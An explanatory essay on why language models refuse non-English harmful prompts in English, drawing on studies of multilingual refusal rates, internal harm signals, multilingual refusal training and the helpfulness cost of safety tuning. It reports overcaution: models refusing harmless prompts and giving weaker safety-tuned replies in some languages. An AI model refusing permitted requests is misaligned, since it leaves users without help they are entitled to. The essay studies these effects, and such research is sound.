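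Instructions from a business that builds a product on the model outrank a guideline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking one. If a system prompt says "Answer in English" and a user writes in Korean, the letter of the instruction requires English, but its spirit depends on whether the business wanted English replies for everyone or just didn't expect Korean users.

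OpenAI revises the Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes for August 2026 that mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* record another update on October 29. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star", meaning that OpenAI is still working to make its models follow it. OpenAI may therefore not have wanted gpt-oss-20b to refuse in English.

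Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. In it, Anthropic allows operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, to prevent users from changing the language Claude responds in, which implies that users can normally change it.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect preferences that users don't state. Its example is a programmer who probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different coding language. The same reasoning would favour replying to a Korean message in Korean, even when the reply is a refusal.

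In another example from the constitution, an operator tells Claude to speak only in formal English. The operator may want to rule out slang, or may want English even when the user writes in French. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document, advises operators who want English in every case to add that the rule holds even if users write in or ask for another language.

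None of these statements requires refusals to be in English. Anthropic's rules let an operator require English, so the same model could refuse in Korean in one product and in English in another. The statements are weak evidence against a general policy of refusing in English, because a more specific rule could appear elsewhere in these long documents or in unpublished instructions.

### How refusal rates differ between languages

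Many models refuse prompts less often in languages with little text, so they have fewer chances to refuse those prompts in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested three small chat models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of the text in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1%, medium-resource languages such as Korean, Arabic and Farsi have 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer have less than 0.1%.

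The table shows how often the models refused harmful prompts, in per cent.

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The average for medium-resource languages was 78.9%, much closer to the average for high-resource languages than to that for low-resource ones. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and its judgments matched people's on 92.5% of 600 replies. It mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

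A model can fail to refuse a harmful request without helping with it. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 7 of 100 harmful Somali prompts, complied with 12 and gave unclear replies to the other 81. Across the four models, some of the unclear replies were in English or another wrong language and neither refused nor complied. Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 25% of the Somali prompts, but 86% of the replies that the judge could classify were refusals. Much of the gap in refusal rates between English and Somali therefore comes from models that can't write a usable reply in Somali.

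Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, gave six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) 440 harmful prompts in nine languages. Before any further training, the models usually complied less often in the other languages than in English. Poor writing may be part of the reason here too, because a model that can't write coherent Irish can't give useful instructions in it.

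Hawkins and colleagues then trained the models on 1,000 harmless examples translated into each language. After training on the Portuguese set, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. In other combinations of model and language, the model became more likely to refuse. The researchers translated the non-English replies into English before grading them, so the grades don't show whether a model had itself switched to English.

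The sharpest contrast in refusals between two languages comes from a test with harmless prompts. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups in English and again in Swahili. A typical sentence began "A [person] tends to...", with a particular group in place of "[person]". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

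Most of GPT-5.2's refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the rate reached 17.8% for prompts about a "Black person". Zhang and colleagues conclude that particular English words trigger the refusals, regardless of what the sentence means. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 did not always recognize the group in the machine-translated Swahili, where native speakers found systematic errors, including a literal rendering of "mixed-race". Some automatic methods also miss refusals in Swahili, so a count of zero may be too low.

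English can influence both whether a model refuses and which language it refuses in. GPT-5.2 refused only English prompts in this test and seemed to need an English prompt to refuse, so the result doesn't show which language it would use to refuse a Swahili speaker. gpt-oss-20b refused prompts in every language, but did so in English. English refusal examples could lead to either result, depending on whether the model applies what it has learned about harm to other languages.

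### A shared signal for harm

Models often detect harmful prompts even in languages where they fail to refuse them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and derived a harmfulness score from the difference. The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other 13 languages. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

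However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses prompts that score above 5. Harmful prompts score 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones score 2 in English and 0 in Khmer. The model can then distinguish harmful from harmless Khmer prompts and still not refuse the harmful ones.

This partly corrects the explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, which found weaker separation outside English. Weak separation still matters in some languages and models, but many failures occur where the separation is good. The score may also reflect the prompts' subjects, since harmful prompts are more often about weapons or fraud. But in experiments, altering the models' internal activity changed how often they refused, which suggests the score measures something refusal depends on.

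### How English refusal examples could lead to English refusals

If harmful requests in different languages produce a similar internal signal, English examples could teach a model to refuse in all of them. The same examples might also link that signal to an English sentence. This is a hypothesis, and it would work as follows:

1. During safety tuning, the model sees harmful English requests followed by replies that begin "I'm sorry".
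2. Training strengthens the link between the signal for harm and that opening.
3. A harmful Korean request later produces a similar signal, which makes "I'm sorry" more likely even though the prompt contains no English.
4. The Korean prompt also makes Korean openings more likely. If the English opening still has the higher probability, the reply will usually start in English and continue in English.

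An invented calculation shows how this could affect refusals without affecting other replies. Suppose a reply can open only with "I'm" or with "죄송" (the start of a Korean apology or, in this simplified case, of any Korean reply). A Korean prompt adds 2 points to the Korean opening. The signal for harm adds 4 points to every refusal opening that the model has learned. The softmax formula then gives these probabilities at a temperature of 1:

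| Korean prompt and training | Score for "I'm" | Score for "죄송" | Probability of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Harmful prompt, refusal examples only in English | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Harmful prompt, refusal examples in both languages | 4 | 6 | 12% |

In the second row, the model hasn't lost its preference for Korean. The learned English refusal is just stronger.

The hypothesis fits gpt-oss-20b well, because that model's ability to spot harmful requests carried over to other languages while its wording stayed in English. If the hypothesis is right, English refusals should also be most common in languages where the signal for harm is strong. The results are consistent with this. On average, gpt-oss-20b replied in the prompt's language 4% of the time in the five high-resource languages other than English, and 14% in the six low-resource ones. But the study doesn't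 separate refusals from other safe replies, and the difference could have another cause.

Other models don't refuse only in English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* lists typical refusal openings that include German, Japanese and Korean words, so the models in that study had evidently learned to answer harmful requests with refusals in those languages. Either their training included such refusals, or they had learned to express an English refusal in the user's language.

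### Training with refusals in the user's language

If the hypothesis is correct, one remedy is to train the model on refusals in many languages. RefusEU includes examples for this purpose, each with a harmful prompt and two replies in the same language, one that refuses and one that tries to comply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these examples to train the model so that the refusal becomes more likely relative to the other reply.

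Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, instructed to decline in the given language and explain why. Software removed replies in the wrong language. A researcher then read machine translations of 100 examples per language and found that all 1,200 preferred replies were real refusals.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that rarely refused anything, using 2,889 examples per language. The next table shows the results for the 8B model in per cent. The second column gives the share of harmful replies, averaged across all 12 languages, and the others give the share of replies in the language of the prompt.

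| Training examples | Harmful replies | German | French | Czech | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 88.1 | 97.9 | 82.1 | 73.8 |
| English only | 2.5 | 44.6 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 23.4 |
| All 12 languages | 3.5 | 56.9 | 22.3 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| All except English | 2.1 | 28.6 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 66.6 |

English examples alone were enough to make the 8B model refuse in all 12 languages. They also made it much less likely to reply in German, Czech or Slovak, as the hypothesis predicts.

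The results for multilingual examples are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Training on them preserved Czech replies, but the share of French replies fell to 22.3%, far lower than after training on English alone. Averaged over all 12 languages, the share of replies in the prompt's language dropped from about 91% to about 68%, whether the examples were multilingual or only in English. Training on German refusals alone reduced the share of German replies to 17.0%, compared with 44.6% after training on English alone. The study doesn't specify which language replaced German.

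Part of the problem may be the amount of training. The set with all 12 languages is 12 times as large as the English one, so training on it could disturb the model's other behavior more. This can't explain the German result, because the German and English sets are the same size.

Another possible reason is that both replies in each pair are in the same language. The model learns to prefer a German refusal to a German answer, but no pair compares a German refusal with an English one. Such pairs would teach it directly which language to use, but the study didn't test them.

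The 70B model, by contrast, replied in the language of the prompt at least 99.4% of the time in every language, even after training on English refusals alone. English-only refusal examples therefore don't always lead to English refusals. The multilingual examples did make this model safer. Its rate of harmful replies averaged 5.1% after English-only training and 0.5% after training in all 12 languages, and in Slovenian it fell from 19.8% to 1.5%.

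The model's starting point limits what we can conclude from the 70B result. Meta had already tuned the model before it lost its tendency to refuse, and by then it replied in the user's language almost every time. A few thousand English refusals were probably too few to undo this. The result might be different for a model whose training had only ever included refusals in English.

### What refusal training costs users of other languages

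The training had little effect on the models' knowledge. On Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages, the 8B model's average score fell from 52.4% to 52.0% after training in all 12 languages, and the 70B model's fell from 73.0% to 72.7%.

Performance on everyday writing tasks fell more. The researchers asked the models to do things like rephrase a sentence or make a polite request, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the 70B model's score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.48 after English-only training, and slightly further, to 3.31, after training in all 12 languages. The 8B model's score fell from 2.05 to 1.14 after English-only training, but only to 1.71 after training in all 12 languages.

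Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured the cost of safety tuning in four larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each model with a version of it that rarely refuses, as a stand-in for the model without safety tuning. Both versions answered harmless prompts that sound harmful, in English and five other languages, and GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful reply. For each language, the cost is the share of comparisons that the version without safety tuning won:

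extra cost in a language = cost in that language − cost in English

Comparing two versions of the same model is better than comparing English replies with Korean ones, because any general weakness in Korean affects both versions equally.

Safety tuning usually had greater downsides for users in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. The gap was large for Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, even though safety tuning protected users about equally well in all the languages. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.3. For Qwen3 32B, the downsides were small in some languages, but only because safety tuning often had no effect there.

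On the hardest prompts, most of the loss of usefulness came from needless refusals. On the others, both versions usually answered, but the safety-tuned replies tended to be less detailed and less practical. Yoon and colleagues grouped the reasons for these losses under informativeness, presentation and integrity, so a switch to English has no category of its own. Their results show that to treat users equally, developers who add safety training in more languages also need to check whether replies are still useful in each language.

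### The objection from harmless prompts

Many English replies have nothing to do with safety. Llama 3, for example, wrote an article about rowing in English in response to a prompt in another language. A model that answers everything in English will also refuse in English, so general instruction tuning on mostly English examples is enough to explain both the ordinary replies and the refusals.

The objection is convincing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 in Korean, because neither model kept to Korean even when the prompts were harmless. Safety examples also made up only about a tenth of the comparisons that Meta used to tune Llama 2, so the model had far more chances to learn to reply in English from general examples.

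The objection is weaker for models that answer harmless prompts in the user's language. If such a model switches to English only when it refuses, general instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. Testing gpt-oss-20b on harmless prompts in the same 11 languages would show whether it answers them in the user's language.

### Missing information about safety data

Even if refusals clearly differed from ordinary answers, that wouldn't show whether the developer intended the difference. Finding out would require knowing more about the training examples, and developers publish little about them. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in more than one language.

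Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that about half of the safety papers that dealt only with English never named the language. Readers of those papers have to infer from the examples that the findings apply to English.

A statement that safety training was "multilingual" also omits the most important detail, which is the language of the refusals. Annotators could write harmful prompts in Korean, Arabic and Farsi and pair all of them with English refusals. That dataset would be multilingual, but it would teach the model to refuse in English. To rule this out, a developer would have to publish the number of refusal examples for each combination of prompt language and reply language.
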